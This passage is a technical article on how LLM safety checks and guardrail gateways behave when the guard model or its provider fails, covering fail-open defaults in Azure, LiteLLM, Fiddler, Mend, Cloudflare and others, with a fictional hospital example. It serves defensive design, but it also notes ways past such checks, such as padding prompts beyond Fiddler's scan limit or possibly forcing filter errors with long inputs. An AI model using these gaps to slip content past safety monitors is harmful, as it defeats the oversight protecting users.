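# When the model behind a safety check fails: silent degradation, provider cascades and alarms

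## How a safety check comes to depend on an outside model

Applications that use a large language model (LLM) often contain a second, auxiliary model that users don't see. It checks the user's message, or the main model's reply before it is sent, and returns "allow" or "block". Chat services use such checks to hold back dangerous advice, and software agents use them before running a command or sending an email. In many cases the auxiliary model runs on the computers of another company, called the provider, and the application reaches it over a network.

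Networks and providers fail occasionally, so an application will sometimes ask for a verdict and not get one. It still has to do something with the message without being told to allow or block it. It may let the message through or use a weaker check. If this produces no error or alarm that the people responsible would see, the result is silent degradation, in which protection is reduced but everything appears to work.

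### One request, from question to answer

A fictional hospital has an assistant that answers patients' questions about their medicines. A patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen with the tablets she got after her heart operation.

1. User input: the application receives her question and adds the hospital's own instructions.
2. Input check: the application sends the question to an auxiliary model. If the verdict is block, the patient gets a fixed message and the main model never runs.
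3. Main model: if the verdict is allow, the main model drafts a reply.
4. Output check: the application sends the draft, usually together with the question, to an auxiliary model and waits.
5. Delivery: the patient sees the draft if the verdict is allow, and a fixed message if it is block.

*SelfGrader* (2026) presents a detector for jailbreaks (prompts worded to get a model past its safety rules) that runs at the input step in this way. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a software library that wraps calls to the company's models, checks the input and output of every call. In an agent, a check can also run after the main model plans an action and before the agent executes it.

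TrueFoundry, which sells software that sits between applications and models, can save time by running the input check while the main model is working. The reply still has to wait for the output check. An engineer's blog post, tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, puts the delay from a small jailbreak detector at roughly 15 to 40 milliseconds per check, and notes that a guard model with 8 billion parameters has queues and occasional long waits like any other LLM.

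The patient's one question has by now caused three calls to models, and two of them serve only to check.

### Why the check runs elsewhere

One reason is that the operator may not have access to the main model at run time. *SelfGrader* says the main model can act as its own guard when the operator has that access, and that a separate auxiliary LLM is used otherwise. Another reason is the effort of building a classifier. According to tianpan.co's *Build vs Buy for Guardrails*, teams tend to see the choice as one between six months of work on their own classifiers and a vendor with a free tier and a five-minute integration. The vendor also sees far more traffic in common categories, such as hate speech or self-harm, so its classifier for them will probably be better than one a small team could run.

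The hospital could write rules instead. A deterministic check, such as a word list or a text pattern, gives the same result for the same input, runs inside the application and needs no provider. But it checks only the wording. A rule against the phrase "lethal dose" would block a nurse's legitimate question about overdose limits and let through the reply "Yes, you can take ibuprofen with those tablets", which contains no suspicious word but is dangerous if the tablets are blood thinners. A model that processes the question and the reply together might detect the danger.

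How many harmful questions a safety check catches depends heavily on the model behind it. For *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,100 harmful medical questions in plausible clinical language, so that simple keyword rules could not filter them, and tested four guard models on them. Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small safety classifier from Meta, blocked 98.6% of the questions, while OpenAI's hosted moderation model blocked 46.0%. OpenAI's model did better on harmless clinical questions, wrongly blocking 0.2% of them compared with 7.4% for Meta's. The test covered only questions, not replies, and did not include a keyword filter for comparison.

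The results for replies are worse. *ExpGuard* (2026) tested a larger version of Llama Guard 3 on specialised material, with the threshold set to flag only 1% of harmless items. At that threshold, the model caught 39.7% of the harmful medical replies.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to directly comparing simple filters with guard models. Its four filters, which are the kind developers use to clean training text, missed the categories that three guard models flagged most: intellectual property, privacy and political speech. This is weak evidence about rule-based checks, because one of the filters, HateBERT, is itself a small classifier, and a flag from a guard model does not prove harm. It does show that the simple filters cover fewer categories, so an operator who falls back on one loses whole categories as well as some accuracy.

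### Four ways the provider can fail

The most obvious failure is a call that returns an error code within moments, because the provider's servers are down, the hospital has used up its quota, or its access key has expired. The application can then detect that it has no verdict.

The application cannot hold the patient's reply for ever while it waits for a verdict, so it sets a timeout, after which it treats the call as failed. A short timeout discards verdicts from a slow provider, while a long one keeps every patient waiting during an outage. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that keeps coding agents from leaking confidential data, waits ten seconds by default. It also treats an answer that it cannot parse, or a decision value that it does not recognise, as a failed check. This is sensible because neither gives the application a verdict it can use.

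An answer that looks normal but is wrong is much harder to handle. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) uses the term "silent API failure" for a faulty response that comes without an error, a timeout or malformed data, and measures such failures in 15 real services. For a safety check, this means a well-formed "allow" on a reply that the model would have blocked if it were working properly. Because the application has received a verdict, it does not apply any of its provisions for a missing one.

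Healthy models also return wrong verdicts. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, cite an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, judged plans for a block-stacking puzzle. The model was working normally, yet it accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans and rejected only one of 55 valid ones. An application cannot tell an ordinary misjudgement from a provider fault by looking at a single "allow". The difference appears only in the rate of "allow" verdicts over many messages.

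Finally, the provider can withdraw access. Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity, belongs to Jigsaw, a unit of Google. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says it will run the service until December 31, 2026, and will not help directly with migration after that. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats the closure as a loss for research as well, because researchers had come to use the service as a measuring tool. Despite the months of notice, an application that nobody maintains will still be calling the service in January 2027. If its code lets comments through whenever the call fails, it will have no toxicity check from then on.

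Errors, timeouts and withdrawn access all leave the check without a verdict, and the operator can decide in advance what should happen in that case. When the model answers wrongly, the check still returns a verdict, so that plan is not triggered.

### Three responses to no verdict

When a safety check fails, an application can fail open and let the message through, or fail closed and stop it. It can also use a degraded fallback, which means it runs a weaker check, often a deterministic one, and follows that result instead.

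*PolicyGuard* fails closed on every kind of error, on the argument that leaked data cannot be recalled while a needless block only annoys a developer. That argument holds where a leak really is that much worse than a needless block. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a permission check for robots controlled by an LLM, also rejects ordinary actions when the check cannot complete, and acknowledges that availability suffers when the check or the network is down. Its design therefore permits a short list of emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous grip or calling a person. Without that list, a robot gripping someone's arm could not let go until the check was working again. The hospital has a milder form of this problem, since a patient who gets no answer at night may guess.

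Failing closed also makes the assistant unavailable whenever the check is down. Suppose the main model and the auxiliary model each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. The assistant then works 99.8% of the time, and its expected downtime in a 720-hour month doubles from 43 minutes to 86.

Degraded fallback is often a reasonable middle option, but there are two objections to it. First, it counts as failing open under the definition in *CWE-636*, an entry in the public catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. MITRE defines "failing open" as a design that falls back, on an error, to a less secure state than other available options, which covers a switch to a weaker check as well as a switch to none. Separate names for the two are still useful, because a pattern check does stop some harm. Second, MITRE warns that administrators get at the least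 a "false sense of security". This warning fits degraded fallback better than a switch to no check, because an operator who knows that "a check is running" has less reason to look for problems.

The other objection comes from Amazon's experience. *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* explains why the company almost never uses fallback, meaning a different mechanism for achieving the same result rather than a retry or a switch to another copy of the same service. Fallback code runs rarely, so its faults can stay hidden for months or years and then surface during an outage. Around 2001, Amazon's web servers were set up to query a database directly if their local caches failed. The caches all failed at about the same time, the database locked up under the load, and the whole website went down along with the company's warehouses. A word list inside the hospital's application will not overload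 anything, but it can be two years out of date without anyone noticing until the night it is needed.

### How an outage becomes "allowed"

All this supposes that somebody chose a response. Often the choice is a by-product of code that someone wrote for another purpose. Here is an output check in pseudocode:

```
flagged = false
try:
    flagged = outside_model.is_harmful(reply)
except any_error:
    log("safety check failed")

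if flagged:
    send(fixed_message)
else:
    send(reply)
```

The first line is routine and gives the variable a starting value of false. When the provider is up, the third line replaces that value with the verdict. When the provider is down, the call raises an error and the program jumps to the exception handler (the part after "except") before storing a verdict. The handler, which its author wrote only to keep the application from crashing, writes a line to a log. The variable is still false, so the reply goes out, even though no line in the program explicitly allows replies that have no verdict.

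The underlying mistake is using a two-valued variable for a check with three outcomes. If the variable started as "no verdict" and the reply went out only on an explicit "allow", the programmer would have to specify what happens when no verdict arrives. OpenAI documents the equivalent of the two-valued behaviour as the default in its Guardrails library, so this is not a beginner's error.

Handlers of this sort have a poor record in other software. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 failures in five widely used data systems. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users. Incorrect handling of non-fatal errors caused 92% of the catastrophic failures, and 35% involved one of three trivial mistakes, such as a handler that was empty or only printed to a log, like the one above. The percentages do not apply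 to safety checks, because these were outages and data losses in storage and processing systems. But the reason for them does apply, since programmers rarely test code that runs only when something else has failed.

The opposite accident can also happen. tianpan.co describes a scenario in which the main model is working but every user gets a refusal for forty minutes, because a general-purpose handler treated the check's timeout as a block. Users complain about refusals, so this fault gets attention quickly.

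### Six hours at the hospital

The hospital and its figures are fictional. Its assistant drafts 1,000 replies an hour, of which 20 (2%) are harmful. The outside model catches 90% of the harmful replies, and a pattern check catches 30%. For simplicity, the example assumes that neither check stops a harmless reply. The 90% is generous given the test results for medical replies, and the 30% is simply an assumption.

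One night the provider goes down for six hours. In that time the main model drafts 6,000 replies, 120 of them harmful.

| During the six hours | Harmful replies delivered | Harmless replies withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Outside model working | 12 | 0 |
| Fail open | 120 | 0 |
| Fail closed | 0 | 5,880 |
| Degraded fallback to the pattern check | 84 | 0 |

With the degraded fallback, 84 harmful replies reach patients instead of 12, seven times as many. Yet the average catch rate over a month of 720 hours is still (714 × 90% + 6 × 30%) / 720, or 89.5%. A manager who compares this with the usual 90% will mistake the drop for noise. Even to measure the catch rate, the hospital needs someone to read a sample of the delivered replies and find the harmful ones that the check missed.

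The hour-by-hour view shows little sign of the failure either. Patients still get answers, at the usual speed or slightly faster. The error rate stays flat because the handler catches each failed call and the patient's request still succeeds. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in software that connects applications to several LLM providers, explains that monitoring counts a request as a success if it returns the web's standard "OK" code within an acceptable time, whatever the content. The failed calls do appear in the application's log, but someone has to open it to see them. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) documented 22 incidents in eight weeks on a single agent system and counted at least 28 occasions on which an error signal never reached a human in a usable form. One system cannot establish how common this is elsewhere, but the ratio suggests that logging an error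 is a less reliable way to alert people than raising an alarm.

During the outage, the number of replies the hospital's assistant blocks falls from the usual 18 an hour to 6. On a dashboard, that looks like a night when the assistant wrote fewer harmful replies. The log of delivered messages lists the 84 harmful replies with the same status as the 5,880 harmless ones, and the patients who received the harmful ones cannot know that a working check would have stopped most of them.

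## Azure OpenAI's content filter: answers delivered unfiltered when the filter is down

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure OpenAI, a service on its cloud platform. It runs a safety filter on the input and output as part of the same request, so customers don't have to write either check themselves. According to Microsoft's documentation, when the filter fails, the customer still receives the model's answer, unfiltered, in a response that looks like an ordinary success.

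### What the filter does

The filter is a group of classification models that process both the prompt and the completion, the text the main model writes in reply. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* (April 2026 version), they cover four categories of harm (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and rate the severity in each as safe, low, medium or high. Microsoft's configuration guide states that the filter normally blocks only medium and high. Customers can also block low, or block only high, with different settings for prompts and completions, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering* (October 2024 version). They need Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off altogether.

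This would meet only part of the fictional hospital's needs. The four categories cover a reply that encourages self-harm, but not a wrong answer about ibuprofen and blood thinners.

When the filter blocks a prompt, the service returns HTTP status 400, an error. When it blocks a completion, the service returns status 200, the ordinary "OK", and sets the `finish_reason` field to `content_filter` instead of the usual `stop` (the model finished) or `length` (the model reached its length limit). If the application streams the reply piece by piece, the service sends pieces until it detects something to block, so the user may already have read the beginning.

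### Three responses in JSON

Azure returns its answers in JSON, a text format made of named fields. The examples below follow Microsoft's but keep only the fields that matter here. This is a completion that the filter blocked:

```
{
  "text": "",
  "finish_reason": "content_filter"
}
```

There is usually no text for the application to deliver by mistake, although Microsoft warns that a long response can occasionally come back in part. A completion that passed looks like this:

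```
{
  "text": "(the reply)",
  "finish_reason": "stop"
}
```

In the third case the filter was down or could not finish in time:

```
{
  "text": "(the reply)",
  "finish_reason": "length",
  "content_filter_results": {
    "error": { "code": "content_filter_error" }
  }
}
```

The text in this last response is whatever the main model wrote, and no classifier has approved it. The only sign of this is the error object, which sits inside a field that the passed response doesn't have at all. A client that reads only the status and `finish_reason` misses it:

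| What happened | Status | `finish_reason` | What the client concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocked the prompt | 400 | none | Blocked |
| Filter blocked the completion | 200 | `content_filter` | Blocked |
| Filter passed the completion | 200 | `stop` or `length` | Fine to send |
| Filter did not run | 200 | `length` in Microsoft's example | Fine to send |

Such code passes every test that a developer runs while the filter is up, and monitoring status codes doesn't reveal the problem either.

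The example of a pass contains no filter data, so a developer who learns from it will take missing filter data to mean that the text passed. If a library between Azure and the application keeps only the text and `finish_reason`, it removes the marker showing that the filter didn't run, and the application can't tell that response from one that passed.

Newer versions of the interface make the two easier to tell apart, because they attach annotations to each response. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* shows a passed completion with an entry for every category, along these lines:

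```
"self_harm": { "severity": "safe", "filtered": false }
```

Microsoft promises annotations in all scenarios for preview versions from 2023-06-01-preview onwards and for the stable version 2024-02-01, according to its guide to configuring guardrails. The examples without annotations are probably just old, since their timestamps are from May 2022. But the sample successful responses in Microsoft's reference for the stable version 2024-10-21 have no filter fields. Developers should therefore check a real response from their own deployment before relying on annotations.

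### Turning the marker into no verdict

Microsoft's own advice, in its list of best practices, is to check that `content_filter_results` contains no error object. That catches the documented case. It still treats a response with no filter data as a pass, however, and a stricter rule asks for positive evidence that the filter ran:

```
if status is 400 and error code is "content_filter":
    verdict = BLOCK
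else if finish_reason is "content_filter":
    verdict = BLOCK
else if the filter results contain an error:
    verdict = NO_VERDICT
else if all four categories have results
        and no result has "filtered": true:
    verdict = ALLOW
else:
    verdict = NO_VERDICT
```

The application delivers the reply on ALLOW. On NO_VERDICT it does whatever the operator has decided in advance. If the application requests several completions at once, it has to apply the rule to each one, because each has its own filter results. It should also apply the rule to the prompt's results, which arrive in a separate field, `prompt_filter_results`, although Microsoft's outage example covers only the completion. With an old API version that sends no annotations, the rule would return NO_VERDICT for every reply, which the developer will notice on the first day of testing.

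The rule is harder to follow with streaming. An application that shows text as it arrives may find the marker only after the user has read the unfiltered part. To prevent this, it would have to hold the text back until the filter results arrive, which would remove the speed benefit of streaming.

When the filter returns no verdict, the application still has the finished reply and can send it to a second check. Asking Azure to write the reply again would require another generation, and the filter might still be down. A check from another company would be a better backup than Azure AI Content Safety. Microsoft notes in its guardrail overview that the built-in filter uses classification models from that service, so one fault could disable both.

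The name of the field can also cause trouble. Microsoft's outage example called it `content_filter_result` in October 2024 and `content_filter_results` by April 2026. Microsoft most likely corrected a mistake in its documentation without changing the interface, since the annotated example on the October 2024 page already used the plural for completions. A live Azure response quoted in *We noticed this issue happening a couple of time*, a post on the forum of Helicone, which makes software for logging calls to models, also used the plural in its results for the prompt. Some doubt remains, because neither example comes from an actual outage and the error that reports a blocked prompt uses the singular.

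A developer who copied the 2024 example into a test for the marker was therefore probably checking for a field that never arrives, and the application would have treated every filter outage as a pass. Accepting both names takes one extra line of code. The rule above is also safer here because it gives NO_VERDICT when it can't find a field.

On Microsoft's community forum, henry_coding101 (2025) reported in *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error* that the filter returned this error every time. The user was trying out blocklists (lists of forbidden words) because the service had failed to detect a Cantonese word for wrist-cutting. Another forum member suggested possible causes, including very long inputs, an outdated interface version and exceeded usage limits, but did not establish which applied.

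This is a single unconfirmed report, so it doesn't show how common the fault is. It suggests that the marker can persist, and an application that ignores the marker would then have no filter until somebody noticed. Microsoft does not confirm that very long inputs can make the filter fail, but if they can, users could cause the failure by padding their prompts.

### Availability for everyone, or protection for those who never look

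Microsoft's design is defensible. The filter covers almost every model that Microsoft sells directly through Azure, so if it failed closed, one fault could take down all the products built on those models, including, say, a tool that summarises invoices and hardly ever produces anything harmful. Customers, unlike Microsoft, know what is at stake in their products, and the marker lets them decide what to do with an unfiltered answer.

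Whether a service should fail open or closed depends on how often its replies are harmful and how bad it is to deliver one. Let *p* be the share of replies that are harmful. For every 1,000 replies during an outage, failing open delivers 1,000*p* harmful ones, while failing closed withholds 1,000(1 − *p*) harmless ones. Failing open is better only if delivering a harmful reply is less than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as withholding a harmless one. That ratio is 49 at the hospital, where 2% of replies are harmful, and 9,999 for an invoice tool with one harmful reply in 10,000. The hospital would surely consider a reply that encourages self-harm more than 49 times as bad as an unanswered question, so it should fail closed. The owner of the invoice tool can reasonably fail open.

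But this defence depends on customers reading the marker. Those who don't read it fail open without having chosen to, and they are probably the customers with the least experience of safety work. The design also fits poorly with Microsoft's rule that only approved customers may turn the filter off, since any customer can receive unfiltered answers during a filter outage.

Microsoft could reverse the default, so that a response without a completed check comes back as an error unless the customer has opted in to unfiltered answers. Some customers would then have outages they did not want, but their users would complain and they would soon find the setting. Users rarely complain about unfiltered answers, so the reversed default seems better. A smaller change would be to give unfiltered completions a separate `finish_reason`, so that code that accepts only `stop` and `length` would reject them.

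### What the newer Foundry pages add

Microsoft now presents the filter as part of Microsoft Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, and calls the settings "guardrails". The June 2026 versions of the guardrail overview and the configuration guide describe checks on the user's input, on an action before an agent sends it to a tool, on what the tool returns, and on the final output. The two tool checks are for agents and are still in preview.

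Neither page explains what happens when a classifier is down. The configuration guide gives a delay of roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds per check, but no time limit after which the service proceeds without a result. The outage behaviour described in April 2026 may well still apply, since nothing on these two pages replaces it. The omission is more serious for agents than for chat, because an operator cannot tell from either page whether an unchecked email would be sent or held back.

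The overview's table of severity settings also wrongly describes "High" as the most restrictive setting, although the same row says it flags only the most severe content. An operator who picks "High" for the strongest protection will get the weakest setting that still blocks anything, even while the filter is working.

### Hosted checks do go down

Microsoft's pages give no figure for how often the Azure filter fails to run, but other companies' public incident notices show that hosted checks sometimes fail. OpenAI, for example, has reported higher error rates and slow responses in its Moderation API, a hosted safety classifier. It fixed the problem by adding capacity and warned that some requests might still fail or time out during the recovery.

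The text of OpenAI's notice has no date, but Pingoru, a site that collects status notices, lists the same updates with times in *Elevated error rates and latency for Moderation API* (2026). OpenAI began investigating on 23 April 2026 at 16:44 UTC, reported the extra capacity at 17:41 and declared the incident over at 17:57, 73 minutes after the first notice.

A longer disruption the previous autumn lasted a little over 36 hours, from 1 to 2 November (OpenAI, *Elevated errors for Moderation API*, 2025). Shorter ones occurred in the spring and early summer of that year, including one on 9 April that also affected image generation (OpenAI, *Increased error rates in Moderation API and DALL·E API*, 2025).

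An operator shouldn't rely on a status page as an alarm. For the errors on 6 June, OpenAI posted its first update at 21:13, almost an hour after they had stopped (*Elevated error rates for omni-moderation-latest between 18:50 UTC and 20:20 UTC*, 2025). None of the four notices gives the share of calls that failed, so an operator can't calculate availability from them.

When the Moderation API fails, the application's own code or a guardrail library determines what happens next. By contrast, AI Security for Apps (formerly Firewall for AI) examines prompts on their way to a customer's model. It is a product of Cloudflare, which runs a network between websites and their visitors. On 27 October 2026 at 16:31 UTC, Cloudflare's *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026) reported intermittent failures in the part that detects unsafe topics. A status monitor run by the Wyomissing Area School District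 later listed the incident as resolved, without an end time.

In *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, Radwan and Deschamps explain that Cloudflare sends each prompt to several detection models in parallel, including Llama Guard 3, which looks for unsafe topics. Each analysis has a hard limit of two seconds. After that, Cloudflare goes ahead with whatever detections have finished, so that a slow model doesn't hold up the customer's application.

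Cloudflare's *Unsafe and custom topic detection* describes two fields that hold the results. One lists the unsafe categories found, and the other is true if any were found. A customer can write a rule that blocks a prompt when the second field is true.

According to Cloudflare's *cf.llm.prompt.unsafe_topic_detected*, that second field is equivalent to checking whether the list is non-empty. A harmless prompt leaves the list empty. If Llama Guard crashes or times out, the list is presumably empty too, so the field is false and the blocking rule lets the prompt through. Cloudflare did not say in its notice whether this happened on 27 October, but the documented design implies that it would have, unless Cloudflare handles failures in a way it has not described.

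Cloudflare had a similar problem with another product that spring. IsDown's *AI Gateway Prompts not scanned for DLP* (2026) records that on 26 May Cloudflare was not correctly scanning certain prompts for confidential data. The page gives the duration as 22 minutes in one place and 6 in another.

An Azure customer can write a rule that detects when a check did not run, but Cloudflare's two topic fields don't allow this because neither has a value for "not checked".

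## Guardrail libraries and gateways: what happens when a check raises an error

Azure's customers get a ready-made filter, but developers who want to choose their own checks often use a guardrail library, which runs inside the application, or a gateway, a server that forwards requests to models and runs checks on the way. Most projects have a setting for what happens to a message when a check raises an error. The default probably matters more, because many operators won't look at the setting until the first outage.

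### LiteLLM: one gateway, two defaults

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that can call outside checking services through a common interface. LiteLLM sends the text, and the service returns one of three actions: `BLOCKED`, `NONE` (go ahead) or `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED` (go ahead with an edited text). According to LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API*, two settings determine what happens if no valid answer arrives:

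- `unreachable_fallback` covers network errors, timeouts and the status codes 502, 503 and 504, which usually mean that a server in between could not reach the service. The default is `fail_closed`.
- `fail_on_error` covers every error, including an answer that LiteLLM cannot parse. The default is `true`, which also stops the request.

If an operator changes only the first setting, messages pass unchecked while the service is unreachable but are still stopped when it returns nonsense. Changing the second lets through every message except those the service explicitly marks `BLOCKED`. LiteLLM then logs each skipped check at its critical level with a call identifier, so the operator can set an alarm on those lines and count the unchecked messages.

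Many vendors have their own integration with LiteLLM, and the setting for what happens when a check fails has several names. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* uses `unreachable_fallback`, as the common interface does. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS*, which covers a Palo Alto Networks service, uses `fallback_on_error`, and LiteLLM's pages on PromptGuard and XecGuard use `block_on_error`. All four integrations fail closed by default.

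According to LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, the `fail_open` setting for Cygnal, a check from the company Gray Swan, is true both by default and in the recommended configuration. An operator who knows LiteLLM as a gateway that fails closed could easily add Cygnal without noticing that it fails open.

Fail-open settings also differ in which errors they cover. TrustGuard, a check from NeuralTrust, has a `fail_open` option that applies to every response other than status 200. NeuralTrust warns that this includes 401 and 403, which a service returns when the access key is invalid or lacks permission. Unlike an outage, which the provider repairs, an expired key causes errors until the operator replaces it. If the hospital used this option and its key expired on a Friday evening, the assistant could run all weekend without a check. LiteLLM's `unreachable_fallback` does not cover 401, so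 an expired key would stop the assistant even if the operator had set it to fail open.

Prisma AIRS has a sensible rule for this. Its operator can let requests through during an outage, but configuration errors always stop them.

### A failure the gateway cannot detect

Fiddler sells a check for personal data and secrets such as passwords, which plugs into LiteLLM's common interface. Fiddler's *LiteLLM Guardrails* describes two settings for failures. By default, LiteLLM's `unreachable_fallback` fails closed and Fiddler's `failure_mode` fails open.

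Suppose Fiddler's servers are up, but the detection models behind them are too slow:

1. LiteLLM sends the patient's message to Fiddler.
2. Fiddler passes it to its detection models and reaches the time limit, 12 seconds by default, without a result.
3. Fiddler logs the failed check on its own side and returns status 200 with the action `NONE`.
4. LiteLLM forwards the message to the main model.

Fiddler's documentation defines `NONE` as "No issues detected", so LiteLLM has received a valid answer and its fail-closed setting does not take effect. Fiddler keeps this default for backward compatibility but recommends `closed` for security-sensitive uses. Its sample configuration also sets `closed`, which protects customers who copy it, but those who write a shorter configuration may leave that setting out.

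The same default applies to long messages. Fiddler scans 50,000 characters per request unless the server's operator changes the limit. In open mode, it lets any free text beyond the limit through unscanned, so a user can get past the check by pasting a long document first.

The interface is part of the problem, because none of its three actions means "the check did not run". Fiddler could still have signalled the failure by returning status 503, and LiteLLM would then have applied the operator's setting.

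### Mend, TrueFoundry and a small project

The guardrail library from the software company Mend runs inside the application and, by default, continues when a check fails. Mend's *Error handling* says a failed check returns a result with `execution_failed=True` and `enforcement_triggered=False`. The application can detect the failure by reading the first field, but if it reads only the second, it can't tell a failed check from a pass, much like an Azure client that ignores the error marker. With `raise_guardrail_errors=True`, the library raises the error instead.

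Mend calls the default "fail-safe", although it lets unchecked content through. Mend lists a bad configuration, a missing dependency and an invalid model name among the possible causes of an error. These problems persist until someone fixes them, so a typo made during installation could leave an application without the check from the start.

TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* describes three enforcement strategies. "Enforce" blocks violations, and also blocks a request if the check raises an error. "Enforce But Ignore On Error" blocks violations but lets a request through if the check raises an error. "Audit" only logs. TrueFoundry describes "Enforce But Ignore On Error" as "the safest default" because an outage at the check's provider won't take the application down. But one of TrueFoundry's reasons for having guardrails is a healthcare assistant that invents drug dosages, and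 during an outage this strategy would deliver those dosages unchecked.

Power RAG, a small open project that answers questions from stored documents, sends each user message to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for a safety check. According to its documentation, the function `checkInput` returns `GuardrailResult.safe()` on any exception, whether the model is unavailable, misconfigured or slow. The developer describes this as a deliberate choice to favour availability and advises others to consider their own risk tolerance.

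When a check blocks a message or removes personal data from a reply, Power RAG writes a record that survives even if the surrounding database operation fails. It writes no such record when the check itself fails, so during an outage the table of these records would look much as it does on a day when the checks found little to block or remove.

| Software | Setting | Default when the check cannot run |
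|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, common interface | `unreachable_fallback`, `fail_on_error` | Fail closed |
| LiteLLM with Vigil Guard | `unreachable_fallback` | Fail closed |
| LiteLLM with Prisma AIRS | `fallback_on_error` | Fail closed |
| LiteLLM with PromptGuard | `block_on_error` | Fail closed |
| LiteLLM with XecGuard | `block_on_error` | Fail closed |
| LiteLLM with Cygnal | `fail_open` | Fail open |
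| Fiddler, inside its own service | `failure_mode` | Fail open |
| Mend | `raise_guardrail_errors` | Fail open |
| TrueFoundry | Enforcement strategy | Operator chooses; TrueFoundry recommends failing open |
| Power RAG | None | Fail open |

### Why two values hide the failure

Power RAG's function has the same flaw as the hospital's output check, with one value for both a pass and a failure:

```
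function check(text):
    try:
        if model_finds_harm(text):
            return UNSAFE
        return SAFE
    except any_error:
        return SAFE
```

Better error handling in the calling program would not help, because the information about the failure is already gone. With `fail_open` on, for example, NeuralTrust's integration code logs a warning that TrustGuard did not inspect the traffic, then returns the status "allow" with an empty list of findings. A person can learn about the failure from the log, but the result returned to the calling program doesn't indicate it.

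Returning UNSAFE on an error would protect users better, but it hides the failure too. In Fiddler's account of LiteLLM's behaviour, the client gets status 400 both when the check finds personal data in a tool call and when LiteLLM cannot reach Fiddler. Before version 1.88.0, a bug in LiteLLM made genuine blocks look like server faults by returning them all with status 500. A program that retries on server faults would have resubmitted messages that the check had rejected.

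The remedy is to return NO_VERDICT as a third value, as in the rule for Azure's responses:

```
function check(text):
    try:
        answer = ask_model(text, timeout)
    except any_error:
        return NO_VERDICT, the error
    if answer is exactly "safe":
        return ALLOW
    if answer is exactly "unsafe":
        return BLOCK
    return NO_VERDICT, "unreadable answer"
```

result = check(message)

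if result is ALLOW:
    continue_with(message)
else if result is BLOCK:
    send(fixed_message)
else:
    record(the reason, the check, the message id)
    apply_outage_policy(message)
```

The operator can still choose to let messages through during an outage, or to refuse them, as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code does in its auto mode. Either way, the operator can count how often the NO_VERDICT branch runs. In a language such as Rust, where the compiler can require a branch for every possible value, code that forgets to handle NO_VERDICT won't compile.

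The function has to be strict about what counts as an answer. LiteLLM's Cygnal integration is a good model, despite its default. Cygnal returns a score between 0 and 1, and the integration treats the check as failed if the score is missing, written as text or outside that range. It also rejects "not a number", a special value that a faulty calculation can produce. This test is easy to forget, but without it a program could let the message through, because a comparison such as "score is at least 0.5" is always false for "not a number". When a Cygnal check fails and the request proceeds, LiteLLM logs the status as `guardrail_failed_to_respond`, which amounts to a third value.

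An application behind LiteLLM can also request these records with each reply. According to LiteLLM's quick-start guide to guardrails, the request option `include_guardrail_response` adds a list with the name and status of every check that ran. The list is empty if no checks ran, and streamed replies don't include it. As with Azure's filter, the application therefore needs positive evidence, which in LiteLLM is the status "success" for each check it expects.

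The same caution applies to checks that never start. TrueFoundry's gateway skips every output check when the application streams the reply, whatever the enforcement strategy. API7's gateway doesn't check uploaded or downloaded files, and API7 warns that the usage records don't show this gap. Neither case raises an error, so an exception handler would never run.

### What to record when a check fails

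*RLM-Cascade* (Wu, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a PayPal system of the same name that lowers the cost of a coding assistant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a cheap model, drafts replies. The system delivers drafts for simple requests directly and sends the others to Claude Opus 4.8, a much more expensive model, which approves or rewrites them. If Claude Opus 4.8 fails, the system returns the draft unverified.

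Those are the drafts that most need verifying. In a set of 39 requests, 64.1% skipped the verifier. It approved the drafts for 10.3% and rewrote them for 25.6%, so it rewrote about 71% of the drafts it received, although its instructions were to approve any draft without a genuine error. In another set of 20 tasks, the verifier received six drafts and rewrote all six, and one rewrite fixed a security vulnerability. These are small samples, and the verifier checks quality more than safety. But any system that sends only its riskiest cases to a check would have the same problem, because failing open would release those cases unchecked.

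The system labels each outcome `SKIPPED`, `ACCEPTED` or `ENHANCED` (rewritten), and Wu and colleagues list no label for a failed verification. If the system counts a draft as accepted when its verification fails, an outage would appear on the dashboard as more accepted drafts and lower costs. Operators would probably notice a complete outage of Opus anyway, because requests that involve tools go straight to it and make up 70–80% of a typical session. A fault that affected only the verification calls could go unnoticed for much longer.

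Failures of Airbnb's customer-support assistant are better documented. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the assistant handles millions of conversations a month. A large model plans each reply and calls tools, and a smaller model writes the text. If the planning model makes an invalid tool call, receives inconsistent results or exceeds its three-step limit, the assistant falls back to a cautious reply based on the information it already has. The fallback cannot invent actions, such as a refund, or bypass the rules that send sensitive cases to a person.

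Every fallback logs its trigger. The log separates infrastructure failures, such as a timeout or a malformed tool result, from policy failures, such as a case with no permitted action. Zhao and colleagues explain that the two need different owners. An engineer can repair a connection but can't decide what the company should offer a guest whose case fits no rule. A single total could also hide a rise in timeouts if policy failures fell at the same time.

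The hospital could divide its NO_VERDICT records the same way. A timeout would go to the engineer on duty, and an expired key to whoever manages the provider account. An unreadable answer from the model would go to the person who maintains the prompt.

### Closed for severe harms, open for minor ones?

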